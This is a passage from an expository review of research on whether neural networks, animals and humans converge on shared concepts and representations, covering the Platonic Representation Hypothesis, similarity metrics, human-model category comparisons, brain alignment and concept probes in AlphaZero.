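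### How far the evidence reaches

The people in all these studies have closely related brains and mostly the same three kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* tries to explain how languages divide up colour in terms of these cells. Finding the same pattern in 110 languages is therefore much weaker evidence than finding it in 110 unrelated kinds of mind would be. It rules out a purely local cultural explanation, but it can't show whether the pattern comes from the structure of the world or the structure of human eyes.

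Concepts that people share with animals are only limited evidence about what a superintelligence would share with us. The last common ancestor of bees and people lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so abilities that both have today may well have evolved separately. But all animals inherited the same basic cell chemistry, live on the same planet, and have to find food and mates and avoid being killed. They mostly deal with things at the scale of bodies, fruit and burrows, and their senses have had a long time to adapt to that scale. A machine that learned from radio signals or the movements of molecules would share few of these pressures.

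Even so, the Pirahã are good evidence against the claim that every capable mind must count. The match between folk and scientific species gives some support to the claim that capable minds usually end up with human-like concepts, and colour gives less. But this support comes only from minds that are related to each other, none of them more intelligent than a human.

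## Whether separately trained neural networks arrive at the same representations

Humans and other animals share ancestors, so similarities in how they represent the world cannot show what unrelated minds would do. Researchers can train one neural network only on photographs and another, with a quite different design, only on text, then inspect every number inside both. If the two networks still form similar representations, shared biology can't be the reason. The cause might be the structure of the world, but it might also be the human choices behind the training data.

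### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a red ball next to a blue cone and a caption that describes it are two records of the same scene. The paper argues that to model photographs or captions really well, a network has to capture the scenes that produced them. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, and the hypothesis likens training data to the shadows that Plato's prisoners see on the wall instead of the objects that cast them.

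Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models that differed in design, training data and training goal. Models that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks represented photographs more similarly to one another, while the weaker models varied much more. They then compared image models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures an image model represented as similar.

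They suggest three causes. The first is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night can use average brightness, but that isn't enough for one that must also name animals and judge distances, so each extra task leaves fewer representations that would work. The second is capacity. Small networks may be unable to contain the best representation and end up with different, worse ones, while large networks can all reach it. The third is a bias towards simplicity, which *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes as the tendency of the usual training method to find structurally simple representations.

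The argument from capacity works only if there is a single best representation. If many are equally good, a larger network just has more possible representations. Cifuentes studies a mathematical version of this problem, in which a network's model of the world is a transducer, a machine with hidden states that receives an action and returns an observation. One of his examples prints 0 and 1 alternately when told to continue and pauses when told to stay. Two hidden states are enough for this. A four-state machine can behave identically, but merging its states in pairs gives the two-state machine. If every machine with a given behaviour could be reduced to the same smallest one, networks that learned the same environment without unnecessary states would have a structure in common.

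Earlier work had shown that, in two restricted classes of transducer, machines that behave identically can be mapped onto each other. Cifuentes proves that, under some further conditions, machines in those classes can still be approximately mapped onto each other when their behaviour differs slightly, as it would for networks trained on different data. But for transducers in general, he finds simple behaviours that very different machines can produce, with no approximate mapping between the machines. So two networks could predict the same world equally well and have quite different models of it, unless something in their design or training restricts the kind of model they build.

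### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare two networks' representations by checking which items each network treats as similar. Each network represents an item as a list of numbers, but researchers can't match these lists number by number, because the fifth number in one network's list has no reason to mean the same as the fifth in another's, and the lists often have different lengths.

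Huh and colleagues mainly used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, they find the k items closest to it in each network and calculate what share of these neighbours the two networks have in common. Suppose k is 2 and the item is a photograph of a cat. One network puts a tiger and a dog closest to it, and the other puts a tiger and a sofa closest. They agree on one neighbour out of two, so the cat scores 0.5. The score for the two networks is the average over all n items:

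score = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> |N<sub>A</sub>(i) ∩ N<sub>B</sub>(i)| / k

where N<sub>A</sub>(i) and N<sub>B</sub>(i) are the sets of neighbours of item i in networks A and B. To compare an image model with a language model, researchers use pictures paired with captions and check whether the neighbours of a picture have the same numbers as the neighbours of its caption.

The original experiments used k = 10 and 1,024 items, so two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. One widely used image model and one language model scored 0.135. That is well above chance, but it means that of the ten pictures closest to a given picture, only one or two have captions among the ten closest to that picture's caption. So the evidence for the hypothesis was always a low level of agreement that rose as models improved, and the claim that the models will end up with one shared representation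 extrapolates that trend.

### Why larger networks can look more alike than they are

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities at once. It takes a table for each network of how similar every item is to every other, subtracts the averages, and scores how closely the two tables match, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that measures like this give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

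One reason is width, the number of numbers a network uses to represent each item. Imagine two networks that give every item a long list of random numbers. Long random lists hardly ever resemble each other, so in both networks each item is similar to itself and to nothing else. The two tables therefore match quite well, although neither contains any information about the items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the items:

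chance CKA = √(D<sub>A</sub> × D<sub>B</sub>) / (n − 1)

where D<sub>A</sub> and D<sub>B</sub> are roughly the number of independent directions in which each network's representations vary. With 1,024 items and 50 directions in each network, chance is about 0.05. With 500 directions in each, it is about 0.49. The neighbour score hardly has this problem, because its chance level depends only on k and n.

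The other reason is depth. A network processes its input in layers, each with its own representation. Researchers usually don't know in advance which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores. Even if the scores were random, the highest would tend to be higher for deeper networks, because they produce more scores.

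Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions while keeping the pictures in order, so that a picture of a cat might go with a caption about a bridge. They do this many times and recalculate the score after each shuffle. The score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. If the real score is 0.40 and this threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. When the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, they also search for the best pair after every shuffle, so that the threshold includes the benefit of searching.

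Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, again with 1,024 pictures and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Even among close neighbours, the networks matched on which items were near each other but not on how far apart they were. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on which items are neighbours.

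### From a thousand items to fifteen million

With only 1,024 items to choose from, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two pictures of cars, almost any reasonable network will place them near each other. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement would hold if neighbours for the same 1,024 pictures and captions were drawn from 15 million items. When they compared the 10 nearest neighbours, agreement between the image model and the language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they compared only the nearest, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

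A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for 15 million items, but it means that the networks share a neighbour for at most one item in about twelve. In a large collection, an image model can reasonably match a photo of a car with another taken from the same angle, while a language model can reasonably match it with a different photo whose caption mentions the same make.

Networks can still agree on the larger collection, since pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same test. Image and language models also continued to agree when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items, however large the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration was over fairly broad neighbourhoods. Agreement at this level shows that two networks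 place an item in the same general group, but not whether they agree on which items are closest to it.

More detailed captions only partly close the gap. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to help write captions of up to 500 words for photographs, but agreement between image and language models stopped improving at about 100 to 250 words. They also tried measures that don't depend on a fixed number of neighbours. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items, agreement between image and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between image models. When they compared the ranking of all distances between items, it reached only 51–58%. The models don't agree only on broad differences, though, because for photographs within one category, such as a single breed of dog, the figure was 77–85%. Borrowing Uexküll's term, they conclude that image and language models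 have overlapping but distinct Umwelten.

They also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend from 2024 had continued as models improved. It had not when improvement was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with an image model less accurately than the newer models' average did.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the captions were partly to blame. Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what is in the picture. The correlation between language models' scores on a broad knowledge test and their agreement with an image model was 0.66 with careful human descriptions, 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 with a set of short machine-written captions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the careful human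 descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the correlation seems to depend on whether a caption describes the picture rather than on its length. But they tested only 21 language models, too few to be confident that 0.66 and 0.46 really differ.

The link also depends on the ability being tested. Closer agreement with the image model correlated with better answers to school science questions (0.73), but not significantly with solving mathematical word problems. This may be because knowing what things look like and where they occur helps more with science questions than with arithmetic. If so, a system could become much better at mathematics without its representations becoming any more like those of an image model.

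With good captions, agreement between separately trained image and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. The image-language score was higher than that of CLIP, a system whose designers trained its image and text parts to match. So the low figure of 0.135 partly reflects poor captions. However, Herbst and colleagues again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their results don't show that image and language models agree on finer distinctions.

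### What the networks might have in common

Two networks could give things the same neighbours because both record the same attributes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes that each thing has a small number of attributes out of a very long list, and that networks represent it approximately by adding up the attributes it has. A lion, for example, might be an animal, large, furry and dangerous. Two networks that both record these attributes will put the lion near the tiger. If one gives more weight to size and the other to danger, the distance between the two animals will still differ from one network to the other. Gröger and colleagues found this pattern of shared neighbours but different distances.

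Bangachev and colleagues compared image and text models using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's long list of numbers as a few active features. The features often matched better between the two kinds of model than the original numbers did. This is some evidence that networks share the parts from which they build their representations, and not only the overall arrangement.

They also found that two text models agree more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement seems to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have about half as much noise in its representation. Sampling error shrinks in the same way as a sample grows. This suggests that more training data would remove some of the differences between networks. Agreement about everyday words is also a poor guide to agreement about things that rarely appear in the training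 data.

### Molecules, materials and mazes

Most of these comparisons involve human language or photographs that people chose to take. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares 59 models that can process molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, and others take the 3D positions of its atoms. A few are ordinary language models, but many were trained only on chemical or biological data.

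The string models and the three-dimensional models of small molecules agreed more than image and language models did in Huh and colleagues' experiments. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that the molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, so a string that lists the atoms and their bonds already contains most of the information in the atoms' positions. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures agreed almost twice as strongly as the best-matched string and three-dimensional models of small molecules.

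Models that predicted a material's energy more accurately also had representations more like those of the best model. The main measure was a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours, one of the measures that still showed a trend after Gröger and colleagues calibrated them. So these results are better evidence that convergence doesn't require human language than the picture and caption studies are.

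The similarity between models is weaker evidence that the world alone is responsible for it. Most of the models that use atomic positions were trained on the same large collection of materials, and developers often get the energies in such collections from computer simulations, which rely on physical theories developed by humans. When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the models in a family tree by similarity, training data mattered more than design. One model trained on small molecules was far from a model of almost the same design trained on materials.

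The models' representations were also similar for a bad reason when structures were very unlike the training data. Nearly all the models then produced representations that contained little information, and what they did contain was nearly identical. The models differed more in which structures they placed closest together, but their overall arrangements became more alike. Strong similarity can therefore mean that several models have failed in the same way. A superintelligence's most unusual concepts would probably concern things that are rare in existing models' training data, and we could learn very little from similarities in how those models represent such things.

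Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that learn to predict what happens after an action, such as pushing a block, moving a rope or going through a maze. All the predicting networks had the same design, but each received its pictures through a different image model, which did not change during training. For two of these image models, the predicting network's representations gradually became more like those of the network with the best overall results, which served as the reference. Similarity usually dropped when training began and then often recovered, so it wasn't just left over from the image models.

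The network that used a ResNet, an older kind of image model, never came close to matching the reference network's representations. It was also much worse at some tasks, such as pushing a block into place, where it succeeded 26% of the time and the reference network 90%. On its own, this would fit the idea that each weak model is weak in its own way. But in one of the mazes it reached the goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the networks whose representations most resembled the reference network's. This is a small but clear example of a network doing a task about as well as others without representing the situation as they did.

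### Translation between networks without a dictionary

A more direct test of whether two networks' representations can be translated is to try translating between them. In 2025, Jha and colleagues did this for representations of text from language models with very different designs, sizes and training data. They had no paired examples showing which representation in one model matched which in the other. Their method relied on cycle consistency, the requirement that a representation translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.

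This is harder in one way than the task of Quine's linguist, who could see the rabbit when the speaker said "gavagai". It is possible only if the two arrangements have a similar and fairly irregular shape. If every direction looked the same, one arrangement would fit onto the other in many ways, with no way to choose between them. The result therefore suggests that language models share more than which items are close neighbours.

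But both models had learned from human text, so the result doesn't show that one could translate a system trained on something else. Other researchers have matched pictures with words in a similar way, without any paired examples. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings, such as collections with only 100 categories, and don't scale to realistic collections of pictures and text.

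### Whether the rival findings conflict

Shi and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements arise from using tests of different strength. Suppose one network puts three items at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a cat, and another puts the same items at distances 1, 10 and 100. The networks agree on the order of the items, and therefore on which one or two are nearest, but not on the distances. Agreement on all distances guarantees agreement on their order, which guarantees agreement on nearest neighbours, but neither guarantee holds in reverse. Shi and colleagues call this system of stronger and weaker tests a lattice, and their explanation the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis implies that networks will agree on all distances, which is near the top of the lattice, but most of their evidence is about neighbours, which is near the bottom.

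Two networks may get a low similarity score even if they have learned the same things. In a simplified mathematical model, Shi and colleagues prove that two networks with different training goals can learn exactly the same relations between items, agree on the order of every distance, and still have a centered kernel alignment (CKA) below the maximum of 1. The difference would then come from how each training goal stretches distances. They are cautious about extending this result, because several of their predictions failed in tests on trained networks that didn't meet their assumptions.

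Shi and colleagues also criticize the calibration that removed most of the trend in CKA. Gröger and colleagues calibrate the best score over all pairs of layers, so the threshold tends to follow whichever pair has the highest chance score. A large network may have one layer with very many independent directions, which raises the threshold for the whole network even if the real match is in other layers. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated scores no longer reversed the trend. They conclude that it is still an open question whether networks are converging in their overall arrangement as well as in their neighbourhoods.

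They think the score falls among 15 million items because a larger collection brings the tenth neighbour closer, so the test compares finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues give a similar explanation. Shi and colleagues also conjecture that the score should fall towards zero only if one network separates items that the other represents almost identically. This seems plausible for pictures and text. Two nearly identical photographs of a street may have captions about a film shoot and a burst water main, which a language model should represent differently. So the lattice explains why the studies got different answers, but it doesn't remove the difference between image and language models.

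### Similar geometry and shared content

Even if networks agreed perfectly on neighbours, that wouldn't establish what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when she sees a horse in bad light, its causes alone don't settle whether it is about dogs. The same problem arose with the network that reacted to both tumours and scanner marks.

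Two networks can match on every test item and still use different concepts. Suppose one network groups photographs of wolves by the animal and another groups them by the snow in the background. If every wolf in the test photographs is standing in snow, and nothing else is, the two networks could have the same neighbours for every item. They would differ only on other pictures, such as one of a wolf on a beach. Adding that picture to the test would reveal this difference, but no finite set of pictures can rule out every alternative, just as no set of emeralds examined so far could rule out that emeralds are grue.

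Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a representation does for the system that uses it. In one family of theories, a state is about dogs if it evolved to help the system deal with dogs. This would exclude neural networks, which never evolved. Nicholas Shea's version also allows a state to acquire a function through learning and feedback, so a network's states could be about things too. To find out what they are about, researchers would need to trace how later parts of the network use them and how they contribute to its successes and failures.

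In model stitching, researchers use a small connecting layer to join the first layers of one network to the later layers of another. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which this worked for two image models, one trained mostly on objects and the other on places. Li and colleagues joined parts of different predicting networks and found that several of the combinations could still plan nearly as well. In these cases, one network's later layers can use what the other's earlier layers produce, which similar geometry alone would not show. But the connecting layer is trained, so it may do some of the translating itself. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks worked together in a similar way although their internal arrangements differed.

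### Which grade of likeness the results support

None of this is good evidence that networks have the same concepts, the strongest grade of likeness, but the low neighbour scores are not good evidence against it either. The Americans who disagreed about what penguins are most like could still have agreed about which birds were penguins. Similarly, two networks could sort every photograph into the same categories but place different photographs closest together within each category. The results are consistent with image and language models sharing broad categories and organising the details differently.

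The case for translatable concepts is stronger. Stitching and unpaired translation both show that something one network has learned can be translated into another's terms and used, and natural latents give a reason to expect this when two models make the same predictions. But all of these translations are between existing networks with fairly similar abilities, and they mostly involve familiar inputs. A superintelligence would predict some things people could not, and might have learned from data they had never seen.

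Similarity scores barely test for a shared framework, even though this is the weakest grade and should be the easiest to support. Two image models can group photographs by likeness in exactly the same way without either representing a chair as something that continues to exist when nobody is looking at it. Li and colleagues' networks are more relevant because they have to predict what a push will do to a block. But even there, a high score would show only that two networks represent the situation in similar ways, which they might do without anything like the concept of an object or a cause.

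## How closely the categories of AI models match human ones

Networks could all share the same categories and still sort the world in ways no person would recognise. Researchers compare these categories with human ones by giving people and models the same task. The models usually sort everyday things into much the same broad categories as people do, but their judgements of which things are most alike often differ from people's.

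### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person or a model gets three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Given a lion, a spoon and a tin toy lion, someone might pick the spoon because the others are lion-shaped, or the lion because the others are metal. Neither answer is wrong, and one choice reveals little. But with millions of choices, researchers can measure how similar two objects are by how often people keep them together across different third objects.

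A program can then work out which properties the choices depend on. It gives every object a weight on each of a few dozen dimensions, which have no names at this stage. No weight can be negative, and most are close to zero, because only a few properties of an object usually stand out. To get the similarity s of two objects, the program multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the results. The predicted chance that someone keeps a and b together and rejects c is

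P(c is the odd one out) = e<sup>s(a,b)</sup> / (e<sup>s(a,b)</sup> + e<sup>s(a,c)</sup> + e<sup>s(b,c)</sup>)

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "metal". The lion has weights of 2 and 0, the spoon 0 and 2, and the toy 1 and 1.5. The toy then has a similarity of 3 to the spoon and 2 to the lion, and the lion and the spoon have a similarity of 0. The formula predicts that about 70% of people will reject the lion, 26% the spoon and 4% the toy. The program adjusts the weights until such predictions fit people's real choices as well as possible. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

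In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 kinds of object and to choices derived from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they calculated which two of three pictures it represented most similarly and counted the third as its choice. The human choices produced 68 dimensions and the network's produced 70, but the two sets of similarities correlated at only 0.55. People mostly judged similarity by what things are, such as food or technology, while the similarities in VGG-16 and the four other networks in the study depended more on how things look, such as round or green.

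Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ. People and the network each had a dimension for animals, and some pictures scored highly on both. But the network gave very low weights to some pictures of animals and high weights to cages and mesh. Someone who saw only the pictures that scored highly on both dimensions would have concluded that the network had the concept of an animal.

Language models differ from people in almost the opposite way. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices each from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. ChatGPT read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini saw pictures. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model, the number earlier work had found for people. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and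 transport. Only people had dimensions for red, white or black things, or for spherical and tubular ones. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock, which people may include in broader ones such as food.

These differences had little effect on the broad categories. Using only an object's weights, Du and colleagues correctly picked its category out of 18 87% of the time with the human dimensions, 83% with ChatGPT's and 78% with Gemini's. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Both models are now several generations old, so newer ones may match people better.

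The gaps between models' categories and human ones seem to depend on what each model learned from. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on features that don't involve the senses or movement, and less well on those that do. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, and the improvement was associated with its training on images. The improvement extended to touch, perhaps because pictures reveal something about how things feel.

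A model's answers can also resemble human judgments more closely than its internal representations do. Du and colleagues compared the two in a pair of models whose internal states they could read. For Qwen2-VL, which handles pictures and text, similarities based on its answers correlated with human ones at 0.70, while similarities based on its internal representations correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the two correlations were nearly the same (0.51 and 0.49). So a model's odd-one-out choices may partly reflect what it has learned about how people compare things.

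### Category boundaries and typical examples

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of more than 40 language models with results from 1970s experiments in which people judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. For each model, a program grouped the words into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

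The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and such ratings are central to many theories of how human concepts work. Shani and colleagues measured how close a model's representation of each item, such as "robin", was to its representation of the item's category, such as "bird". For most models, this closeness correlated with human typicality ratings at less than 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best usually matched human typicality ratings less well than the models' input layers did.

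Despite this result, the models may still know which birds are typical, because they could store that information somewhere other than in the distances between words' representations. Most language models would probably choose the robin if asked for a typical bird. People seem to arrange a category around its best examples, and the result shows that models can put things in the right category without doing so.

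Shani and colleagues also asked whether models and people make the same compromise between simple categories and detailed ones. They scored each set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × D

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category provides about which item it is, and D is how far items are, on average, from the centre of their category (measured as a squared distance). The number β, which they set to 1, determines how much this spread counts. With eight items, a single category provides 0 bits, two categories of four provide 1 bit, and eight categories of one provide 3 bits. More categories cost more bits but reduce the spread, and a lower L means a better compromise. The models' clusters always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep extra detail because it helps them reason flexibly.

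However, the comparison favours the models, because the program that formed their clusters chose groups to make this kind of spread small, whereas people formed categories like furniture for other purposes. Human colour words came close to the best possible compromise when the measure was how well a listener could identify the colour from the word, so whether human categories look wasteful depends on what they are supposed to preserve. Models with a lower L also didn't tend to score higher on a standard test of knowledge, so there is little reason to expect more capable models to move further from human categories in this respect.

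### Dimensions that many vision models share

If the visual world favours certain concepts, they should appear in many different models, and people should recognise them. Mahner, Lam and colleagues tested this with 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They used 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and broke down the similarities between photographs in each model into 50 dimensions. They matched each dimension with its counterpart in every other model and averaged the agreement, after correcting for chance. The resulting universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The highest score possible in practice was about 0.84, because repeated analyses of the same model didn't agree perfectly.

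Human raters looked at the pictures that scored highest on 1,059 of these dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped pictures at least partly by subject, such as animals or food. So people can understand most of the dimensions that recur across models.

Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of cells in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a part of the brain that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. The correlation between how universal a model's dimensions were and how well it predicted this activity was 0.74. For predicting human odd-one-out choices, the correlation was 0.76. Both correlations are strong, but the predictions themselves were poor. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of the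 human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

Larger or more accurate models did not have more universal dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks converge as they improve. The less universal dimensions also contributed as much as the more universal ones to the similarities a model finds between pictures. Someone who kept only the dimensions they could name would miss much of how a vision model compares pictures.

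### Comparing models with brains

People's brains seem to have more in common with one another than these models have with people. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) used scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. A program used each person's scans alone to learn a separate representation of what that person had seen. It then rotated one person's representation to line up with another's, without any examples of both people looking at the same picture. For 515 pictures that everyone had seen, one person's response could be matched to another's response to the same picture 78% of the time. On average, the right picture ranked 2.7th out of 515, compared with about 258th by guessing.

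This result concerns only people, but the researchers also matched people through AI models, by translating each person's scans into a model's representation of the pictures. The right picture then ranked between about 5th and 8th on average, even when the model had learned only from text. Models' representations therefore contain much of what people's visual responses have in common, though not all of it.

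In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) lists ways networks and brains still differ. Networks account for only about half of the variation in how cells in the inferior temporal cortex respond, much the same as ten years ago. He cites a 2025 study in which image models above about 70% accuracy on a standard test predicted these cells' responses less well than less accurate models did. Muzellec and Kar (2026) also found it harder to predict a network's units from brain cells than the reverse. Mineault infers that networks represent many features that brains don't, and that some may be too fragile to be useful on new pictures. Networks and brains could still share a small set of dimensions that account for most of the large differences between pictures.

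*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies on language. Several found that larger models predict people's brain activity better. But one found that this advantage shrank or reversed after correcting for the larger models' use of more numbers to represent each word. In another, models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. If that is right, most of the growth in language models' abilities has not made them more like the brain.

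A system may also resemble the brain in parts that contribute little to its performance. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models puzzles such as continuing the pattern AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They compared the models' attention heads, components that select which earlier words to draw on, with electrical signals from the front of people's brains during the same kind of puzzle. They counted a head as brain-like if its outputs differed between the eight types of pattern in the same way as the brain signals.

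They then removed heads and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number at random. Removing the heads that mattered most for the answer lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal did. For the most brain-like heads, the difference was at most 12.8 points, and reaching it required removing nearly twice as many heads. Some heads attended mainly to the symbol that appeared only once, which people also tended to look at. Removing those hurt performance less on average than removing heads at random.

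This result is a clear reason not to infer from a model's resemblance to the brain that it solves a problem as people do. But it covers only one kind of puzzle and one averaged brain signal, which may reflect where people looked as much as how they reasoned. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva trained language models to resemble brain activity less while keeping their ability to predict words. According to Pinier and colleagues, these models did worse on other language tasks. Both results could be right, because training a model to be less brain-like changes far more of it than removing a few attention heads does.

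### What models inherit from people

Nearly all of these models learned from things people made, so they may have got their human-like categories from us. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* concludes that a model can acquire important aspects of human concepts just by learning to predict text. However, a model that learns to predict English will learn what English speakers call furniture, whether or not that category would be useful to other minds.

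Human categories don't seem hard to learn from text. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older systems that learn only which words tend to appear near each other, matched the human categories in Shani and colleagues' study about as well as many modern language models did. Photographs reflect human concepts too, because people photograph things they already have concepts for and usually put one of them in the middle of the picture. Many vision models also learn from labels that people chose.

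Language models can agree even on something the world doesn't settle, such as the best metaphor for time. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers described time as either a river or a weaver, according to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, rechecked this using answers from 43 models that Jiang's team had shared. They found a river in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%. In 15 newer models, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this example overstates how much models agree in general.

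A river is a reasonable metaphor for time because it flows one way, but so is a train, which keeps moving, or a candle, which burns down and doesn't grow back. Trains and candles appeared in only about 4% and 2% of the newer models' answers. Nothing about time makes a river so much better, so the most likely explanation is something the models share. Their developers may have trained them on the same texts, on one another's outputs, or to give similar kinds of answers. Jiang's team suggested causes of this kind but did not test them. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so we don't know whether the models agree more than people would. Strong agreement between separately developed models is not enough to show that their answers reflect something about the world.

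Language and labels can't explain all of the agreement. In Mahner and colleagues' study of 162 vision models, those trained on pictures without captions had at least as many universal dimensions as comparable models trained on both. Macaques never learned human labels either, yet models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of their brain cells. But people took the photographs, and monkeys' visual systems are closely related to ours. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their models come from work on tasks that people find useful.

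The training pictures also affect the result. In a separate comparison of four networks, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056 for universality, while those trained on varied objects scored about 0.10. Models of molecules and materials don't depend on photographs, but they often learn from simulations based on human physics.

A cleaner test would need a system that had learned from data nobody had written, framed or labelled, such as continuous recordings from cameras and other sensors at random locations. Its designers couldn't select versions by how well they recognised objects with human names, because that would reintroduce human categories. The test items would have to come from the same kind of recordings, not from a list of things with English names. People and the system would both sort these items, including some new to both.

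Researchers should also predict in advance which human concepts the system will find. If the structure of the world determines which concepts a system learns, it should find dogs and trees but not weekends or birthdays. If it finds those too, human data probably leaked into its training. To check that the system uses a concept such as "dog", researchers could remove the parts that seem to represent it and see whether the system's predictions about dogs get worse.

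A cheaper test would be to delete every mention of one category, such as birds, from a language model's training text, then describe robins and penguins to the model and see whether it still groups them together. But the model would have learned everything else from people, including how they divide up other animals, so success would be weaker evidence than the same result from the sensors.

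## AI systems that solve problems with concepts people did not supply

Models that learn from human text and photographs may inherit human categories, so systems that found their own solutions are a better test of whether AI needs human-like concepts. A few such systems exist, all narrow, and researchers have looked inside them for concepts. The patterns they found may be real concepts or may only work in one setting. If they are concepts, it remains to be asked whether they are new and whether people can learn them.

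### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. Its designers gave it the rules but no human games or advice. A neural network estimates the likely outcome of a position and which moves are worth considering, and a search procedure uses those estimates to play out promising lines.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in the network. A linear probe estimates something a chess player would recognise, such as whether the king is in check, from a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer. The researchers fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. They also ran the probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, to check whether the concepts were easy to calculate without the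 network's training.

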